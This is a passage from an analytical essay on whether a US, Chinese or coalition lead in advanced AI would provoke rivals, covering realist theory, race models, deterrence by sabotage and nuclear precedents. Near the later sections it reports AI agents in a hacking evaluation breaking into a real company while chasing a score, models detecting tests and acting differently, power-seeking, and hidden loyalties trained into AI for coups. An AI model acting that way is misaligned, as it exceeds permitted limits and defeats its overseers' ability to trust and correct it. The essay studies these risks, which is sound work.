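Chinese officials instead warn against any small club that keeps AI to itself. A club of democracies is the obvious example. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. But a state that is behind gains from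 rules against exclusion, so these statements are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

### Intentions can change

Some scholars think that the leading state's present aims shouldn't reassure anyone. Offensive realism, a theory associated with the political scientist John Mearsheimer, starts from the fact that no world government protects states from each other. A state can't be sure what others intend, and even if it could, their intentions might change. Its safest course is therefore to become as powerful as it can and stop anyone else from dominating. Maurizio Tinnirello's *Offensive Realism and the Insecure Structure of the International System* (2019) applies the theory to AI. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the claim that a decisive AI advantage would replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy headed by one state.

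If offensive realists are right, it's a mistake to ask whether the United States or China would make a better leader. Even a benign leader could turn hostile after a single election, coup or succession, and nobody would be able to resist it. This argument gets stronger as the lead gets larger and longer. A seven-month lead may end before the government changes, but a permanent lead would be safe only if every future government were benign.

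But offensive realism has trouble explaining why the United States faces no hostile alliance of Canada, Britain, Germany and Japan. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt of Harvard University proposed that states balance against threats and not simply against power. He thinks a state looks more threatening if it:

- has more people, wealth and technology
- is close by
- has forces that are good for attacking
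- seems to have aggressive intentions

Most of his evidence comes from alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, but he also applies the theory to the Cold War as a whole. The American side was much richer, so a theory based on power alone predicts that Western Europe and Japan would have joined the Soviet Union against it. They sided with the United States instead, because the Soviet Union was closer, had a huge army suited to invasion and seemed more aggressive.

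Walt's theory implies that any state's lead in AI would alarm others, but how much would depend on which state led. AI might also change how much each of Walt's four factors matters. Hacking tools work equally well anywhere, so distance would protect states less than it did from Soviet tanks. If the leading AI were equally good at attack and defence, other states could learn little about the threat from its design and would have to rely more on guesses about the leader's intentions.

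The public in most countries doesn't trust either superpower very much to regulate AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey, covered 25 countries and included more than 28,000 adults outside the United States. In the median country, 37% of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 27% trusted China, and 53% trusted the European Union.

Pew asked whether people trust governments to regulate AI, which isn't the same as trusting them with the world's strongest AI. It conducted the interviews in early 2025 and didn't survey China or Russia, whose reactions to an American lead matter most. Governments also know more than the public about what their allies are doing. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that most of the world would find an American lead reassuring.

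### Checks on the leader's rulers

People who would prefer a democracy to lead usually argue that courts, legislatures, elections and a free press limit what its rulers can do. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this case at length. Amodei ranks the actors he fears most. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state that it has already used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Democracies with strong AI come second. Non-democratic countries that host large data centres come third because they could seize the computers and run other people's models on them. AI companies, including his own, come fourth.

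His main concern is that AI would remove a limit on repression. An autocrat today needs soldiers, police officers and informers, some of whom will refuse the worst orders. Automated drones would carry out those orders, and an AI that could read everyone's messages could list all the government's critics before they organised.

That argument is strong on life inside China but incomplete on other countries' security, because many repressive governments don't attack their neighbours. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. Political scientists have found that democracies rarely fight each other but do fight non-democracies, so a democracy in the lead would reassure France more than Iran. Amodei replies that a government with an overwhelming lead could extend the same tools of control abroad. That depends on a decisive advantage, which faces the difficulties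 Fearon describes, though Amodei is less confident than Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive.

Democratic checks also depend on people, so AI could weaken them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how heads of state, military officials or the leaders of frontier AI projects might use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, but AI systems might obey orders that people would refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

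Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways someone could use AI to seize power without the help of people who might refuse. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone could train hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people adopt, believing they are neutral. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

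The third route is a problem for anyone who wants one state to get far ahead. The larger one project's lead, the fewer people have access to the best AI and the fewer can resist its misuse. America's best models are closed, while most leading Chinese firms publish theirs, so no small group in China has exclusive access to the best Chinese model. But the Communist Party could stop them from publishing, and no Chinese court or legislature could overrule it.

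Amodei has moved towards the view that democracies need new limits. In January he called for an absolute ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda, and worried about drone armies that a handful of people could control. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned that AI's speed and power create the conditions for a surprise seizure of power that bypasses democratic oversight. He proposes that autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders.

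Democracies still start with an advantage here because they have working courts and opposition parties that can pass such laws, and China doesn't. But that advantage lasts only if they act before the technology arrives, because a lead in advanced AI could change the institutions that make the United States a democracy today.

### Promises and allies

The leading state could calm its rivals by promising not to attack or exploit them, if they believed it. Any promise is hard to believe when the state making it is about to become much stronger, but some states' promises might be more credible than others'.

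Democracies have an advantage in making credible promises. In a 1994 article, Fearon argued that leaders lose support at home if they make a public commitment and then back down, and that democratic leaders may lose more. Outsiders can also read a democracy's laws and newspapers, which makes secret cheating harder. But a newly elected government can abandon its predecessor's commitments. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again when Trump returned. In 2018 it also withdrew from the nuclear deal it had helped negotiate with Iran in 2015. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that an American promise about AI would last.

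China changes its leaders less often, which should help it keep its promises, but outsiders see much less of how its government makes decisions. Its record is also mixed. In 1984 it promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its own legal system and freedoms for 50 years after the handover in 1997. Britain says the national security law that Beijing imposed in 2020 broke that promise, which Beijing denies.

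Yan Xuetong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks credibility is central to leadership. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), he argues that a rising state can displace a leading one if its political leadership is better, and that a leading state keeps its followers by being reliable. Like Walt, he thinks conduct matters as well as power, but he doesn't assume that democracies behave better.

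A coalition might make more believable promises than any single member, because several governments would have to agree to break them. That only works if the other members can stop the leading one from acting alone. They have some power to do so, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But the models are mostly American, so allies also have to trust Washington not to cut them off, a worry that became more practical in 2026. If one member owned all the frontier models and the others just used them, the coalition would look to Beijing little different from an American lead.

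### The entente proposal

Amodei put forward the best-known plan for a leading coalition in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He called it an "entente", after the alliances that European states formed before the First World War. It works roughly like this:

1. A group of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds AI quickly, and slows its adversaries by denying them chips and the machines that make them.
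2. It uses its lead to become militarily superior.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support.
4. Its remaining adversaries become so isolated that they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

Amodei compared the third step to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. He thought even a temporary lead might be enough if the coalition used it well.

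In January 2026 Amodei still wanted a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies to achieve "predominance" in powerful AI, defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their worst abuses. He called blocking chip sales to China perhaps the most important single step, because China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly to prevent biological attacks, but he also wanted an international taboo against AI-enabled totalitarianism. The June essay adds binding domestic rules under which independent experts would test the strongest models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a release. Anthropic also argued in 2026 that democracies "must lead" in both developing and deploying AI. Anthropic would profit from many of these policies because it sells AI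 to the American government and competes with Chinese firms, though that doesn't make the policies wrong.

Another argument for a clear lead has little to do with democracy. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei worried that if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, it would make sense for both to keep pushing the technology forward. Leopold Aschenbrenner also warns against a tight race in *Situational Awareness*, calling it the greatest danger, and thinks a comfortable leader could use some of its lead to work on safety. But this argument supports a clear Chinese lead just as well as an American one. It also assumes that the leader would slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current American government would, because it has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

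They also think Aschenbrenner skips the hardest part of his plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Amodei's version offers China better terms, but China would still have to accept permanent military inferiority to a group that openly aims to contain it. Offensive realism predicts that China would refuse. Walt's theory leaves more room for agreement if the coalition's conduct reassures China, but military superiority would make that reassurance harder.

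In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the proposal as contrary to America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of the two governments. His main reason is that we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a coalition that raced to AGI would get a system it couldn't use safely.

### How bad would a rival's lead be?

Whether a state should race depends partly on how much it would mind coming second, which depends on who its rival is. Suppose, for illustration, that a state values its own lead at 100 points, a disaster such as losing control of its AI at 0, and its rival's lead at L points.

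If the state holds back and works carefully, it has a 40% chance of leading and a 60% chance of coming second. If it races, there is a 15% risk of disaster. If it races and no disaster occurs, it has a 60% chance of leading and 40% of coming second.

| | Hostile rival (L = 20) | Tolerable rival (L = 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = **52** | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = **82** |
| Race | 0.85 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20) = **57.8** | 0.85 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70) = **74.8** |

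So the state should race against the hostile rival and hold back against the tolerable one. Racing and holding back are equally good when L is about 42. The two columns differ only in the state's opinion of its rival, not in the technology, so a government that exaggerates its rival's hostility will take risks that it shouldn't.

But the rival's hostility doesn't justify racing when the risk of disaster is high enough. With L at 20, holding back becomes better once that risk exceeds about 24%. Even if a rival's lead were as bad as a disaster (L = 0), holding back would become better once the risk exceeded one in three.

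This example leaves out the rival's own choice. If the rival races and loses control of its AI, the careful state suffers too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which hasn't yet been peer reviewed, includes this in a model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which makes it slower but safe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

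Depending on these numbers and the gap between the two states, they end up in one of four "strategic worlds":

- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each would pause if it expected the other to, but would race if it didn't.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, because a catastrophe would be so bad that racing isn't worthwhile whatever the other does.
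- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses, since it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The paper's formulas give the borders for two equally capable states with W = 1 and low randomness in who wins (0.1 on the paper's scale). If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time. Both race if C is below about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. They are in the Trust world if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause if it is above 8.9.

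If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning an equal contest and C is 2, we get the Subversion world, where the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.3, the laggard pauses too. A leader whose victory other states could accept therefore makes slowing down safer for everyone, including itself.

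More randomness also makes a joint pause more attractive, because cutting corners gives a state less of an advantage. If randomness doubles to 0.2, two equal states start to prefer a joint pause at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

Roussel and colleagues call the careful option a pause or moratorium, but in their equations someone still wins when both states choose it, so it represents slow and careful development better than it represents a ban. W is the same for both states, so the model can't represent a world where an American victory would frighten China more than a Chinese victory would frighten America. The model also assumes that the states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and that the race ends as soon as one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that differing beliefs about catastrophe, or a race that continued after the first win, could change the results. They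 also expect that more than two competitors would make pausing harder.

The 15% risk is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The thresholds depend heavily on the 15% figure, so we can't use the model to determine which of its scenarios matches the real world.

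They do think the world is moving towards a pause, because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Their evidence includes expert statements since 2023, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned that poll and campaigns for a ban. Despite rising concern, the American government still cites the danger of falling behind as a reason to avoid regulation.

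### Eight futures and four policies

Scenarios can include more detail than a formal model, which has to reduce national identity to a number. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), by Barry Pavel and colleagues at RAND, describes eight possible futures, which differ in whether a few actors or many develop AGI and in who gains from it. In some, the United States comes out ahead, alone or with other democracies, and in others its authoritarian rivals do. In others still, power moves away from governments altogether, AGI becomes an independent actor, or AGI development stops.

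RAND's main finding is that the centralisation of AGI matters a great deal. If a few states control AGI, it matters which of them leads, because the winner could gain a large advantage over the others. If many companies and countries have it, it matters less which state got it first, and governments have to worry more about what everyone else does with it. RAND's eight scenarios are stories to help planners think, so they shouldn't be taken as equally likely outcomes.

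Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sort the future by policy instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. One of their four scenarios is an American national project to gain control over AI development worldwide, which they base on the writings of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. They rate each scenario for four dangers:

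| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private firms with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

"Lock-in" means harmful values or institutions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher rate this danger as high for the American project even though a democracy would run it, partly because someone inside might use it to seize power. These ratings are their opinions, and they favour the halt, but the table does show a possible benefit of a single national project, which would keep dangerous models away from terrorists better than many competing firms would.

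### What if no leader can control its AI?

The differences between possible leaders matter little unless the leader decides what its AI does. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state might not control a superintelligence. The AI itself could then end up at the top of the new hierarchy, above the state that won the race, whether an American or a Chinese company had built it.

Their argument starts with AI training. Developers reward a model for doing what they want, but the reward is only a stand-in for their real goal, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn it. Good behaviour in training also doesn't reveal why a model behaves well. Frontier models can often detect tests, and sometimes act differently as a result. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more power and without being switched off, so an AI might resist human control even if it isn't hostile to people.

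Some evidence supports the early steps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. The agents ignored limits in pursuit of a score, but this doesn't show that a superintelligence would take over the world, and experts remain divided about that. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI's pursuit of power is a large threat to human survival or that it's no threat.

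If the objection is right, racing to keep superintelligence from a rival makes little sense, because the rival couldn't use it either. The calculation about holding back also changes, since the risk of disaster might be far above 15%. Neither superpower would gain from the other losing control, so even governments that distrust each other would have a reason to make each other's AI safer.

Which state leads would still matter to some extent. Governments differ in how much risk they accept, whether they listen to their own scientists and whether they would admit to an accident. A cautious government might notice the danger and stop before building something it couldn't control. The objection is also weaker for AI that its owner can still control, because it then matters who the owner is. For example, an AI that finds ships for missiles could change the outcome of a war over Taiwan long before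 anyone builds a superintelligence.

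## Would rivals attack a state that was pulling ahead?

A state that is falling behind can try harder, accept second place, or attack the leader while it still has a chance of success. The last option is a preventive attack, which uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An attack on an AI programme could involve missiles, hacking, sabotage or the murder of researchers. A state doesn't have to be reckless or badly informed to launch one.

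### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so some peaceful division of whatever two states are disputing would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to agree on such a division. No court enforces promises between governments, so a rising state can't bind itself to the terms it offers now and can demand better ones once it is stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that if power shifts far enough and fast enough, this problem can cause war even between states that know everything about each other's strength and aims.

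In a simple example, a leader and a laggard dispute a prize worth 1 a year for two years. The laggard is still strong in the first year. If it fights then, it has a 70% chance of winning the prize for both years, and it loses 0.2 from the war either way, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2.

By next year, the leader's AI will have cut the laggard's chance of winning a war to 30%. Fighting then would be worth only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the laggard, so the leader will have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the leader gives up the whole prize this year, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to the laggard, so the laggard attacks.

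Both sides lose from this war. If it costs the leader 0.2 as well, the leader can expect only 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 from fighting. Suppose the leader instead gave up everything this year and 0.3 next year. It would keep 0.7 and the laggard would get 1.3, so both would prefer this deal to war. But next year the leader will want to give up only 0.1, and the laggard knows this, so the deal works only if the leader can make a binding commitment in advance.

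A smaller shift in power wouldn't cause a war. If the laggard's chance of winning fell only to 60%, it could count on 0.4 next year, and peace would be worth 1.4 to it even without a promise.

The leader's identity matters here because some states' promises are easier to believe. The laggard can prefer peace even if it isn't certain the leader will keep its promise. If the leader might give it either 0.3 or 0.1 next year, the laggard prefers peace as long as it thinks the chance of getting 0.3 is above 50%. A leader that other states partly trust could therefore avoid a war that a distrusted leader with the same AI would provoke.

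But advanced AI makes trust harder. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the theory to a United States about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and describes two difficulties. The things that restrain America today, such as its need for trade and allies, might not restrain it once it was far more powerful. Its intentions might also change, as offensive realists warn, perhaps because of the new power itself.

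Uncertainty about the technology makes war less likely, at least in this example. If the shift in power never comes, fighting next year will still be worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to the laggard. So it attacks this year only if it is more than 75% sure that the shift is coming, and few governments could be that sure about AI.

Nuclear weapons help keep the peace in two ways. They make fighting today more damaging. If war does 0.6 of damage to the laggard instead of 0.2, fighting is worth only 0.8 to it, and it prefers peace even if it gets nothing next year. They also protect the laggard next year, as long as they still work, because the leader can't take anything that the laggard would risk a nuclear war to keep. The situation is especially dangerous if the laggard believes the leader will soon be able to disarm it. Fearon gives reasons to doubt that AI could make this possible, but the laggard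 might still attack if its government doesn't accept them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to act against any state that tries to dominate the world through AI, and they think this threat could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive who told Trump earlier that year to win the "AI War".

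Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state falling behind in AI has good reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If the rival controls the superintelligence, the trailing state's survival depends on the rival's goodwill. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. They also argue that AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, so a state that bids for dominance should expect sabotage and shouldn't bother trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself.

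They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic actions:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers tamper with the training data, the weights or the chips, so that the finished model is worse than its developers expected.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers shut down data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or bombs destroy those facilities.
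5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker hits many data centres at once, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Training a large AI model is unpredictable, so a developer might blame bad luck for a failure that a hacker caused. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but the possibility still matters to their argument because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still sabotage it during construction.

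Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation, but that it won't stay stable by itself. To keep it stable, states would have to tell each other how they would respond to a bid for dominance, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would need hacking tools good enough to make missiles unnecessary, and data centres far from cities in case hacking failed. They would have to keep large numbers of chips away from reckless regimes. And they would need to distinguish a superintelligence project from a data centre that runs chatbots, by spying or by inspecting each other's facilities.

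The largest data centres would have to stay vulnerable to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their missile defences, because a state with good defences might feel safe enough to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify these data centres.

### Would the threat work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at RAND, were among the first critics of MAIM. They responded in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* within weeks of MAIM's publication, and one of them later summarised their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

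Before attacking, a government would need to know what its rival was doing. The RAND essay doubts that intelligence about AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to do it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also expects China to follow American projects closely, because American security probably isn't good enough to prevent it.

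Finding a rival's AI project is easier than knowing what it will produce. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, Chinese spies could report accurately on an American project and their government still might not be alarmed.

It's also unclear when a state should act. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step seems worth a war. The most natural threshold for acting in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human involvement, but that stage has no clear starting point, so an outsider would struggle to spot it. The escalation ladder partly answers this objection, because a government can start with minor sabotage rather than stake everything on one judgement.

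An attacker would also face many targets. According to the RAND essay, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that an attacker doesn't have to destroy the computers if it can poison the data or corrupt the model, and that it can also threaten things other than data centres. That answer is strongest when the target is a single training run at a single company. The United States has three frontier companies, and an attacker would have to keep slowing down all of them. It would also have to act early, because a company can store copies of a finished model in many places.

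The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, but neither Bahrain nor the Emirates has nuclear weapons. Bombing data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be much riskier because the United States and China do. If nobody expects a government to carry out such an attack, threatening one won't deter its rivals.

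Hendrycks and colleagues accept that risk because they think the alternative is worse. Patell and Guest quote a later article by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, which claims that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If that's right, reassurance can't replace the threat of sabotage. But a state that is behind can prefer peace without complete trust, as long as it trusts its rival enough to think that attacking would be worse.

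Low-level sabotage is much more plausible than war. The laggard in the earlier example can expect 1.2 from fighting and at most 1.1 from peace. Suppose it can also sabotage the leader's AI project, which lowers its own payoff by 0.05 and has a 50% chance of delaying the shift in power beyond the second year. If the leader still gives up the prize this year, sabotage is worth 1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.1) − 0.05 = 1.25 to the laggard, more than either war or doing nothing.

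Rivals might well sabotage each other's AI projects, but the sabotage wouldn't necessarily deter anyone. A covert attack works best when the victim never notices it, and a state can't be deterred by something it doesn't know about. To deter, the attacker has to reveal what it can do, which helps the victim fix the weakness. Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem, because everyone knows what a warhead does and a missile submarine stays dangerous after its existence becomes public.

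### The case for racing is also a case for attacking

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what follows if superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, without trying to predict whether it would. The argument for an American race to superintelligence depends on two assumptions. The first is that the first state to build it could defeat all others, including nuclear powers, and the second is that governments understand this and care about their survival. If both hold, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to start one.

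A rival would have to act before the leading state's project succeeded, since afterwards it couldn't resist. It might prefer a chance of nuclear war to certain subjection. Katzke and Futerman think it might choose a limited attack, using hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited.

They consider three ways a state could race without risking an attack by its rivals. The rivals might not realise what was at stake, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. The state might keep the project secret, but that is probably impossible at the scale required. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but then the race is close and the leader can't count on victory.

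Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a "trust dilemma", where each state races only if it expects the others to. This is much like the Trust world in the model by Roussel and colleagues. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race even if it knew that the others wouldn't. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a way to verify that nobody was building superintelligence could end the race.

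The argument is strong against people who firmly hold both assumptions, as Leopold Aschenbrenner does. It is weaker against someone who wants to lead for ordinary economic or military reasons and doubts that anyone could disarm a nuclear power. It also treats belief as all or nothing. A government might think superintelligence has a 20% chance of being decisive, and those odds could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI but not going to war with a nuclear power.

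In the 2025 RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash looked for the conditions under which a state would attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in all of them, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

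The leader could instead be the attacker, which reverses the usual worry that the laggard would attack. There are good reasons to expect this. Once one state has AGI, nobody has to guess whether the technology is real or what it can do. The leader would also be stronger than its target, and might think that its new AI made an attack easier and safer. And a leader whose monopoly is about to end expects to become weaker, which is the laggard's reason for attacking in the two-year example.

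Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, pointed out a dilemma in these findings. The danger depends on leaders believing in powerful AI, so explaining the technology to governments could make an attack more likely, but keeping them ignorant also seems wrong. Another RAND project, an exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, offers some support for the link between belief and aggression, though the support is weak because participants didn't have to live with the consequences of their choices. They considered what the American government should do if China might reach AGI first. Their views on the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered responses that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended acting against China's AI progress.

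Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) also doubt that preventive war is likely at present. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. It's also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as writing software.

An attack could become more likely if it became obvious that one side's AI was improving itself at an explosive rate. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk to avoid falling permanently behind. A war could also start because each side overestimated its own strength and expected to win, since AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missile arsenals.

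Rendall and colleagues worry about Taiwan in particular. The two superpowers already have a serious dispute over it, and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A Chinese blockade or invasion would therefore do enormous damage to American AI, whether or not that was the purpose. The AI race could lead to conflict there without either government deciding to attack the other's AI programme, if it made both less willing to back down in a crisis that had started for other reasons.

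Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives another reason why Beijing might not attack. China could let American firms pay to develop AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to make better use of them. Under that plan, it would want American research to continue. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

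Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wasn't interested. In April 1964 a State Department study estimated that an attack would put China's facilities out of operation for perhaps four or five years at best, and concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

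China held its first nuclear test on 16 October 1964. American intelligence had expected a plutonium bomb and a test after the end of the year, but the Chinese used uranium. So an attack might have missed an important part of the programme, even though American satellites and spy planes had been photographing large, fixed industrial sites for years.

The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack, and the response was discouraging. By then China had a small number of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union couldn't be sure of destroying them all. The two governments began border talks in October. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow was serious or was trying to frighten China into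 negotiating. The threat was dangerous either way, because Chinese leaders believed it enough to leave Beijing and put their forces on alert.

Israel attacked a rival's nuclear programme on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The conditions were unusually favourable. Iraq's programme depended heavily on one building, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, but Israel suffered little retaliation.

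It is unclear whether Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor succeeded. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that Iraq's pursuit of a bomb had been hesitant before the raid. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme that had far more money and staff and used a different method. Iraq still had no bomb when a much larger war stopped the programme in 1991. An attack on an AI project could likewise convince a half-interested government that superintelligence was worth a national effort.

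In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied the years from 1941 to 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if they had recently fought the country that owned it, if the two had very different foreign policies, or if that country was highly autocratic. This is some evidence that how threatening a technology seems depends partly on which country has it. If AI follows the pattern, the United States would be more tempted to attack a Chinese project than a similar project in a democracy.

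In the Chinese and Iraqi cases, the state considering an attack already had nuclear weapons (almost certainly, in Israel's case), and its target was weaker, with few or none. Both cases therefore look more like a leader protecting its advantage, as in Burdette and Demelash's finding, than a desperate state that has fallen behind. They provide little evidence about whether China would attack a more powerful United States.

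Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which attacked a country with a far larger economy because its leaders expected to be even weaker later. They could see that the American navy was growing much faster than theirs, and the United States had cut off most of their oil. The war ended in disaster for Japan. China's position is much better than Japan's was. It has its own AI industry and can wait, and its nuclear weapons would still protect it in most scenarios. But if a rival combined a large AI lead with harsh economic pressure, China's position would move closer to Japan's.

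### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into three strategies, each of which changes a different part of the attacker's calculation.

Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed. A state can shoot down missiles, hide important facilities, strengthen its defences against hackers and spies, or keep spare capacity so that no single loss is crippling. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and some measures slow down AI research. Defences with gaps may achieve little, because the attacker will choose the weakest point. Denial also works badly against very cheap attacks. If a hacking attempt costs almost nothing, a rival may as well try even when it will probably fail. Mueller's version of this strategy includes striking the rival's forces first, which could cause the war it's meant to prevent.

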